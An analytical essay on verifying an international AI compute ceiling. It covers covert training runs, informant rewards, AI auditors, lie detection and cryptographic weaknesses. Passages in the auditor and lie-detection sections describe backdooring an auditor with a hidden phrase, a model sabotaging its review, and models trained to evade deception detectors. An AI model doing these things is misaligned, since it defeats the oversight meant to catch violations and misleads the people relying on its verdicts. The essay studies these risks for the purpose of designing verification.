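|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people for 10 years | 0.2% | 5% | 39% |
| 300 people for 10 years | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 300 people for 30 years | 4% | 59% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 people for 30 years | 11% | 95% | almost 100% |

At the lowest leak rate, a project of 300 people, about the peak size of South Africa's nuclear program, would probably stay secret for thirty years. The true rate could be even lower, because Grimes could use only secrets that eventually came out. It could also be higher, because a larger share of a small team knows something worth leaking.

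Staff turnover helps the verifier. If 15 of the 300 staff leave each year and are replaced, about 735 people have learned the secret by the thirtieth year. With a yearly leak probability of 1 in 10,000 per person, the chance of a leak over the thirty years rises from 59% to about 79%, provided that former staff are as likely to talk as current ones. A government can reduce this risk by keeping the same people for longer or by telling each of them less. Leaks are also not independent, since a war or a change of government may lead many people to talk at once, and the arrest of one may silence the others.

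### Rewards and asylum

A verifier can try to raise the leak rate by offering rewards and safe exits. If these raised it from 4 to 40 leaks per million people per year, the chance of exposing a project of 1,000 people over thirty years would rise from 11% to 70%. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protections for whistleblowers, and Kokotajlo wants governments to introduce them now.

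A large reward would be cheap compared with the project. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 500,000 chips cost $15.5 billion, so a reward of $100 million would be less than 1% of the cost of the chips. The American program for reporting financial fraud pays a share of the money that regulators collect. A treaty body might never collect a fine from a state, so the parties would have to pay into a fund beforehand.

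The verifier should pay informants only after confirming their reports, or people will make up reports for the money. A useful informant could give a location, chip serial numbers or the names of suppliers, which inspectors can check without revealing the informant's identity. An informant who can offer only a memory of a conversation is much harder to reward fairly.

Money is of little use to an informant who cannot leave the country. Asylum would have to cover the informant's family and begin before inspectors had finished checking the claims, because the informant is in danger from the first report. Pasechnik could go to Britain and Alibek to the United States, the Soviet Union's main rivals. An American exposing an American project might not want to flee to China, so some neutral countries would have to offer protection too.

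Rahman expects rewards to work poorly against states. A government can choose staff with close families, keep their passports and watch them for years. It can also call a defector a spy or a fraud. The parties to a ceiling could respond by agreeing in advance that a detailed report from an insider is enough to justify a challenge inspection.

### Fewer chips every year

A covert project also becomes smaller as methods improve. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in two years. Suppose that such a run is just enough to produce a forbidden capability. If training becomes r times as efficient each year, the number of chips for a run of the same length after t years is

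20,000 ÷ r^t.

Rahman assumes that efficiency would rise 1.5-fold a year under a strict treaty. At that rate, about 2,600 chips would be enough after five years and 350 after ten. If efficiency instead kept rising about threefold a year, as it has recently, about 80 chips would be enough after five years and a single chip after nine.

The last figure is probably too low. A small group of chips may not have enough memory for a capable model, and some abilities may require a minimum amount of computation, whatever the method. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the fastest gains come from innovations that help mainly in large training runs. But the ceiling becomes hard to enforce long before one chip is enough to exceed it. If the number of chips needed falls 1.5-fold a year, the project shrinks in less than two years to below 10,000 chips, roughly the size at which data centers start to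 become hard to spot. After about eighteen years, it fits within the sixteen-chip limit in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden facilities would fail before the other parts of verification. Inspectors can monitor registered chips however low the limit is, but not chips in a building they haven't found. A lower limit also increases the number of actors who could cheat, because only a few states could hide 20,000 chips, while a university could own 80.

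Alexander likewise writes that once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful states can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. He thinks the parties should achieve what they want from a deal within a few decades, but a permanent ceiling would have to last longer than that.

### The longest run worth starting

A cheat with few chips could train for longer. The longest worthwhile training run depends on how quickly hardware and methods improve, because a project that starts later can use better versions of both.

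Suppose a project wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts T years before that date, it has T years to train, but it is stuck with the chips, methods and budget of its starting day. If these improve at a combined rate g, starting T years early makes each year of training worth less by a factor of e^(−gT). The useful total is therefore proportional to

T × e^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. A run longer than this produces less than a shorter run that starts later.

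Parshall takes the formula from a 2022 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and others. The rate g is the sum of three growth rates, for hardware per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At recent rates these multiply by 1.37, 3 and 3.5 each year, so

g = ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5 ≈ 2.67, and T ≈ 0.375 years, or four and a half months.

Under a strict treaty, Rahman expects yearly growth rates of 6%, 50% and 3%, which make g about 0.49 and T about two years. Parshall therefore gives inspectors two years to find a covert run.

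A treaty that slows AI progress makes longer covert runs worthwhile. The same 20,000 chips can do more than five times as much computation in two years as in four and a half months. If the treaty were so effective that only algorithms improved, by just 12% a year, the longest worthwhile run would be about nine years. A cheater could then complete 10^27 FLOP with about 4,500 chips instead of 20,000.

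A nine-year run also gives inspectors and informants nine years to expose it. The formula assumes that a project can't change its methods once it has started, but developers can often improve an existing model, so they would have less reason to wait for better methods.

### One percent a year

Suppose that detection works so well that there is only a 1% chance each year of a breach that nobody notices. Over a century the chance of at least one is

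1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The yearly chance would have to be about 1 in 2,000 to keep the total over a century below 5%. None of the methods described so far has been tested well enough to support a claim that precise.

If the yearly risk of a breach stays constant, however small, a breach eventually becomes almost certain. For a ceiling to be permanent, the yearly risk has to keep falling. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 18%, even after a thousand years. If it starts at 0.1% but grows by a tenth every year, as it might if a breach requires fewer and fewer chips, the cumulative risk passes 50% after about 45 years.

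The agreement may not last long enough for this to matter. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the scenario's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6% a year, six times the risk of a secret breach in the example. At the same rate, the deal would have about a 4% chance of lasting fifty years without collapse or serious impairment. Agreements that survive their first decade may become more stable, but Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the START treaties only a few decades.

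### Slower research

Limits on research would make the number of chips needed fall more slowly. In Plan S, researchers regard AI development the way biologists regard human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower than before. Another participant in the launch thread doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. The commenter imagined an American agency of 200 people spending months working out whether an Indian company's new training data had made its model more capable, by which time other companies had copied the idea.

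The table shows what each possibility would mean for the project that starts at 20,000 chips.

| Speed of research | Yearly efficiency gain | Chips after 10 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 3-fold | less than 1 | 6 |
| Half as fast | 1.73-fold | 80 | 13 |
| Rahman's estimate under a treaty | 1.5-fold | 350 | 18 |
| Ten times slower | 1.12-fold | 6,700 | 65 |

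Even the strongest restriction only delays the problem, though 65 years is a long delay. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a taboo would probably not be enough to achieve that delay, and states would probably need massive, intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance. The line between legal and forbidden research would also be much less clear than for cloning. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work, so nobody has a good estimate of how long such bans would delay the problem.

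Another option, proposed by one commenter, is to make it a crime to share important AI discoveries, as the United States has done with some military radar research, and to station Chinese researchers in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese ones. Someone else replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it on hidden chips. Restricting publication would keep the discovery from universities and criminals, but not from the states best able to hide a large project.

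### A falling limit and fewer chips

The parties could lower the compute limit as efficiency rises. If efficiency rises 1.5-fold a year, they would have to cut a limit of 10^27 FLOP to about 10^24 after seventeen years, and to about 10^22 after twenty-eight, to hold capability steady. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

This keeps the rule meaningful but does not help find a hidden site. Each reduction also makes compliance more burdensome, since honest owners have to register or give up equipment that used to be legal. Governments would have to agree on each reduction, and an actor planning to cheat could argue that the latest one was unnecessary.

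Reducing the number of chips would be more useful. The commenter who favored a stricter shutdown proposed destroying many existing chips, the most advanced factories and the EUV machines those factories need, and estimated that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years. That estimate may be too high, since another participant noted reports that China had completed a prototype EUV machine in 2025 and was aiming for working chips by 2028. But while no new chips were available, a covert project could not replace chips that failed.

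The number of hidden chips might then fall for other reasons. Owners might sell theirs to a buyback program, a new government might reveal chips its predecessor had hidden, and intelligence agencies would have more time to search. In the first decades, these losses would have to outpace gains in efficiency to reduce the stock's total computing power. If 10% of hidden chips disappeared each year while efficiency rose 1.5-fold, the remaining stock would still become 35% more powerful each year. If efficiency rose by only 12% a year, the stock's power would stay about the same.

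### Stronger defenses

The parties could also try to make a breach less harmful. If defenses prevented lasting damage from nine in ten undetected breaches, a 1% yearly chance of such a breach would mean a 0.1% yearly chance of lasting damage, or about 10% over a century.

How realistic this scenario is depends on what the forbidden AI could do. If it needs factories and armies of robots, other states have a good chance of noticing and stopping it. Inspectors could watch for unexplained industrial growth even if they never found the chips. A cyberattack needs no factory, as the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 showed, and defenders would have to strengthen their software before they knew what the attack was.

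Plan A has an advantage here over a permanent ceiling, because the defenders' AI keeps improving until the pause in the mid-2030s, when it matches top human experts. Under a permanent ceiling, defenders can still repair software, stockpile vaccines and make better use of the AI they have, but their AI stays at the ceiling while a covert project's AI may be well above it.

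## AI systems as inspectors and as concealers

Stronger AI would help both inspectors and cheats. When a ceiling takes effect, a cheating state has to hide its chips with AI no better than the inspectors have. Once its covert project passes the ceiling, it may have better AI than anyone searching for it, so the inspectors' best chance of finding the project comes early.

### Combining weak evidence

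A hidden data center may leave faint traces in satellite images, customs data, electricity bills and bank transfers, none of which would justify an inspection alone. AI can read far more of these records than human analysts can, and combine them. If the clues are independent, the calculation is

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ...

where each ratio is how much more common a clue is at hidden sites than at ordinary buildings. Suppose one large building in 10,000 hides a forbidden data center, and each of four clues is ten times as common at such sites. A building with all four then has about a 50% chance of being one. If two of the clues measure the same thing, as a large power supply and large cooling towers do, the four are worth only three and the chance is about 9%.

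Agencies already use AI for some verification work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that the organization that runs the nuclear test ban's sensor network uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Intelligence agencies use software to look for illicit purchases in trade, shipping and financial records. But sites that states have disguised are still difficult to detect automatically in satellite images, and secrecy, testing rules and bureaucracy can keep promising software out of use for years.

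A cheat can also use AI to plant false evidence, such as years of plausible invoices for a sham bitcoin company. False records are hardest to sustain when someone outside the cheat's control recorded the same event, as an exporting country does when it logs a shipment. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but overwhelm analysts with noise and disinformation, and concludes that human sources will matter more. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where spies will operate.

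### An auditor that forgets

Much of the best evidence is in AI laboratories' code, training logs and research notes. No state wants a rival's inspectors to read these, because people remember what they read. An AI model could read them instead, report only a verdict and then be erased.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*, set out the general idea. Their simplest example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. For a ceiling on AI, the design could work as follows:

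1. The parties agree on a model, its exact instructions, the kinds of records it will read and the answers it may give, such as "compliant", "violation" or "unclear".
2. They load the model onto computers in a sealed room with no outside connection, and each side checks the model's hash.
3. The prover supplies its records. Where network taps recorded hashes of the same data, the room's computers confirm that nobody has changed it.
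4. The model reads the records and chooses an answer.
5. A separate, simple program blocks anything that is not on the list of permitted answers.
6. The operators erase the memory and cut the power, so the next audit starts from the same state.

The short list of answers limits how much information can leak. If there are k possible answers, n questions reveal at most n × log2(k) bits. One verdict with three options reveals no more than 1.6 bits, but 256 yes-or-no questions could reveal an entire 256-bit encryption key. The parties therefore must agree on which questions the verifier may ask and how many.

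*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype of a related system that answers in free text. It ran three small open models on an H100 in a protected mode that stops the machine's operator from reading the data. In a reading test without added safeguards, two of the models revealed sensitive details every time they were asked hostile questions, and the third did so more than half the time. With extra training and another model checking and rewriting the answers, at most 3% of answers leaked anything. But if each answer carries an independent 3% risk, a hundred hostile questions have a 95% chance of extracting something. Limiting the system's answers to a fixed list of verdicts would be much safer for state secrets.

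A verdict of "violation" with no explanation is hard to act on, since the accused state will deny it. The auditor could give a full explanation to the prover alone, which could then correct an error or open the relevant files to human inspectors.

### Who builds the auditor

The verifier's main fear is that the AI auditor will overlook violations, and the prover's is that it will leak secrets. If the prover builds the auditor, a hidden phrase in the records might always make it answer "compliant". If the verifier builds it, its verdicts might encode the prover's secrets. The prover can limit leaks by controlling the auditor's output channel and counting the bits that pass through, so it makes sense for the verifier to supply the model and the prover to control its output.

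The prover will also want to examine the model, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that access to an open model lets an adversary work out in private which inputs fool it. They suggest that a public model could check a private one inside the sealed environment. The verifier could also register the hashes of twenty auditors in advance and choose one at random on the day.

The hardware is another obstacle. Duddu and He assume everyone trusts the chip manufacturers, such as Intel and Nvidia, and they leave out side-channel attacks. China is unlikely to accept either assumption. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the H100 and H200 also have no built-in way to guarantee that the model retains nothing, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off between audits. The neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose is one possible site.

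In a Lawfare article, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organization. Harack thinks the protected modes of current chips are probably good enough for commercial secrets, but would not rely on them against a great power. He also argues that code makes a better inspector than a person, because all sides can check every byte and design it to retain no data. This is true of the software around an AI auditor but not of the model itself, since nobody can predict the model's output in a new case by reading its billions of parameters.

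Scher identifies further problems with using AI to review a laboratory's code. Someone might trick the reviewing model, the model might sabotage the check, or inspectors might be unable to confirm that it reviewed every file. This kind of review also does not help find undeclared laboratories.

### Proofs for the monitoring software

AI that is good at finding software flaws could help a cheat break into network taps, cameras and sealed facilities, but it can also help remove those flaws. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be extremely slow. For example, the proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

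Proofs suit rivals because neither side has to trust the author. Each can run its own proof checker, a much simpler program that confirms every step, so even an untrusted AI system could write the proof. For a network tap, the parties might prove that the device sends out only hashes of the traffic that entered it. For the software around an AI auditor, they might prove that no answer depends on an earlier audit, a use of formal verification that Shumailov and colleagues also suggest.

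A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. A tap with proved software could still contain a hidden circuit, leak data by radio or run different software from the version in the proof, and someone could lay a cable around it. Nobody knows how to write "this research does not advance dangerous AI" as a mathematical statement, so no proof would support the auditor's most important judgment.

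### Lie detection

If inspectors could tell when people were lying, they could ask officials about secret projects, but present methods are not good enough. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. An older MIT Technology Review article found little evidence that the AI systems companies sell as replacements work.

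False alarms make screening especially difficult. Suppose a lie-detection test is right 90% of the time, and ten of 10,000 researchers belong to a covert project. The test would flag nine of the ten, along with 999 honest researchers. Scher suggests that even a weak signal could justify further investigation, but it could not justify an accusation. Even a perfect test would detect only what a person believes, so a minister who had not been told about the project could sincerely deny it.

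Lie detectors work better on AI models than on people, because researchers can examine the calculations that lead to a model's answer. *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that simple detectors can identify 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Inspectors might use one while asking a company's model whether it had helped with forbidden research. But FAR.AI also found that including a detector in training can make a model either honest or better at evading detection. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught most lies and the training kept the model close to an honest original. A company that wanted to cheat could train its model with a weak detector and let it drift further from the original, making it more likely to learn evasion.

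*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), by a member of the AI Futures Project, calls for faster development of lie detectors and privacy-preserving AI auditors. It recommends developing lie detectors openly, so that no single government or company controls them.

### A covert project with few people

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret, as *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out, and AI could make that number very small. At a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, cutting the staff from 300 to 10 would lower the chance of a leak over 30 years from 59% to 3%.

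Scher expects that once AI can do AI research, a covert project will need only computing power, whereas today it also needs rare experts. Technicians will be harder to replace, because large sites need frequent repairs, which people will have to do until robots can. But technicians can do this work without knowing what the chips are computing, so they might reveal the site without being able to show that it broke the rules.

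Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements, which might hinder a cheat who relies on AI workers. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A state that had the model's files could try to train the refusal away, so this safeguard would work better against small groups that rent AI from a company.

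AI can also help a cheat plan its deception. It could test thousands of cover stories, building designs and power schedules against the inspectors' known methods and keep the ones that pass. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, studying an earlier version of the detection software helped the evader disguise training. Inspectors could keep some of their methods secret and change them often, but states may be reluctant to allow instruments they cannot examine.

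A cheat might also use AI to design hardware that inspectors would not recognize, such as a processor that calculates with light or one that looks like ordinary network equipment. Scher proposes monitoring the main suppliers of chip design software and the few factories that make advanced chips, because manufacturers learn a lot about the chips they make. This would probably catch a company that ordered a strange chip from TSMC, but not a state with its own design software and factory.

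### Signatures and hashes after the 2026 discoveries

Location checks, chip licenses and usage reports rely on digital signatures, and network taps rely on hashes. In November and December 2026, AI developers announced new weaknesses in cryptography, so these tools may no longer be safe.

On November 30, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods intended to withstand quantum computers. The main result is a faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break ML-DSA, the US standard for lattice-based signatures, though the group expects the attack to improve. NIST, the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. Common hash functions rely on different mathematics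 from lattice cryptography.

Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses that they have not published, and outsiders cannot tell whether these weaknesses affect the signatures in current AI chips.

If a signature method were broken, a cheater could forge replies from chips that used it, and chips with the method fixed in hardware might need replacing. The harm from a broken hash function depends on the flaw. If a cheater can create two records with the same hash, they can swap an incriminating record for a harmless one, but only if they prepared both in advance. The harm is greater if they can create a record to match any existing hash, because they could then falsify records going back years.

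The parties could guard against this by having each tap compute two hashes with unrelated methods, so that a cheat would have to break both. They could also rehash old data with a new method while the old one was still secure. A 100,000-chip data center might produce 1.26 billion gigabytes of data a year, which twelve devices working at 40 gigabytes a second each could rehash in a month.

The actor most likely to find a new flaw in the cryptography used for verification is one that already has AI above the ceiling, and it would have strong reason to keep the flaw secret. Inspectors would therefore still need seals, cameras and physical counts of chips, even if all the known cryptography seemed sound.

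### A simulation of secret nuclear programs

Allison and Herzog simulated how AI might change the odds of detecting a secret nuclear weapons program. They gave one score, P, to a state's ability to hide a program and another, D, to the world's ability to detect it. They call the difference the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI = P − D.

At the start, in 2025, P is 20 and D is 50. Hiding improves along a smooth curve, because companies keep improving AI for commercial reasons. It levels off at 120, because even excellent AI cannot remove the need for uranium or plutonium. Detection improves in steps, because governments have usually upgraded it after a crisis. The chance of detecting a program is

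0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)).

That gives 98% when detection leads by ten points and 12% when it trails by ten. In the model, states also begin secret programs at an assumed rate of 0.05 a year. In some versions, this rate can rise up to fourfold once hiding becomes much easier than detection.

The table shows the chance that at least one secret program goes undetected within ten years. The modest plan has two small detector upgrades, in years 3 and 7. The ambitious plan has three large ones, in years 1, 3 and 6, and makes detection more sensitive to the gap between the scores.

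| Time for hiding technology to double at first | Modest upgrades | Ambitious upgrades | Modest, with more attempts | Ambitious, with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detectors nearly eliminate the risk when AI improves slowly, but they hardly help when it improves fast and the number of attempts stays the same. In the fastest case, hiding overtakes detection after about 13 months with modest upgrades and 17 months with ambitious ones. The 33% is also close to the model's maximum, which is 36% with 0.05 attempts a year and at least a 10% chance of catching each.

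The best result looks better than it should because the analysis stops at ten years. If the slowest case continued past that point with no further upgrades, hiding would overtake even the ambitious detectors after about four months, so a permanent ceiling would need new upgrades indefinitely.

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and nobody has measured its starting scores. In the simulation, AI also keeps improving, whereas an effective ceiling would slow the growth of P. Such a ceiling is close to what they recommend for the fastest case, which is to restrict the technology and reduce states' reasons to cheat.

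### Better monitoring and better spying

Even a state that intends to comply may resist stronger detection. The political scientist Jane Vaynman argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that technologies that help verify an agreement can also help states spy on one another. AI makes this problem worse by extracting more information from the same access. Photographs of a data center on a military base might once have shown only the center's cooling equipment. With good enough AI, a rival might use the same photographs to estimate how many aircraft the base can support, so the owner would allow fewer photographs.

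An AI auditor avoids much of this trade-off because the verifier learns only what the auditor is permitted to report. Satellites and drones offer no such protection. But if a rival can already see a base in detail from space, an on-site inspection reveals less new information, so better spying may sometimes make inspections easier to accept.

### Heat, energy and materials

One argument in the inspectors' favor is that no intelligence, however great, can get around the physical requirements of computing. Computers give off heat, and chips need factories. A training run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s uses about 390 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which is hard to conceal if the run lasts a few months.

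Physics allows much more efficient computers, though. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. An H100, with its cooling, uses about 1.4 × 10^-12 joules per operation. Even if each operation erased 10,000 bits, efficiency could still improve roughly 50,000-fold. A thousandfold improvement would cut the run's energy use to 390 megawatt-hours. Spread over a year, that is 44 kilowatts, less than two of the sixteen-chip islands use. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence is possible without conspicuous heat.

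Manufacturing is a stronger constraint, at least for some time. AI might design a far better chip in a day, but someone would still have to build the machines to make it, purify the materials and correct the faults in the first batches. Inspectors who control existing chip factories and watch for new ones could delay this work even if they could not detect the finished computers.

### Detection before advantage

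Another argument is that a violation matters only if the cheat gets far enough ahead before anyone stops it. Suppose a project needs T months to gain a lasting advantage, other states need r months to stop it once they know, and inspectors have a chance h of discovering it each month. Their chance of discovering it in time is

1 − (1 − h)^(T − r).

If a secret project takes two years, governments need six months to respond, and inspectors have a 5% chance of discovering it each month, their chance of discovering it in time is 60%. If AI makes the project three times as fast, it takes eight months, which leaves inspectors two months to find it and lowers their chance to 10%. Tripling the monthly chance of discovery raises this only to 28%, because the response still takes six months. If governments needed eight months to respond, inspectors would have to discover the project on the day it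 began.

A shortage of chips gives inspectors more time. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that cutting computing power to a tenth would make the final, AI-driven stage of progress about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. A six-month stage would then take three years, and the inspectors' chance in the example would be 79% (54% to 88% across the interval). Finding most of a cheat's chips is therefore valuable even if some stay hidden.

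But some advantages don't need a long lead. Mythos Preview found its attack on HAWK in only 60 hours. And because legal AI would stop improving under a fixed ceiling, even a slow secret project would eventually get ahead, unlike the one under the dam in *AI 2040*.

A covert project may also become harder to find as its AI improves. Suppose the monthly chance of discovery starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth every month. Inspectors then have only about a 40% chance of ever discovering the project, and more than half of that chance falls in the first six months.

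The parties could try to prevent this by giving the inspectors AI above the ceiling. That would require an exemption for the most powerful AI system in the world, and every party would have to trust the people who controlled it and protected it from theft.
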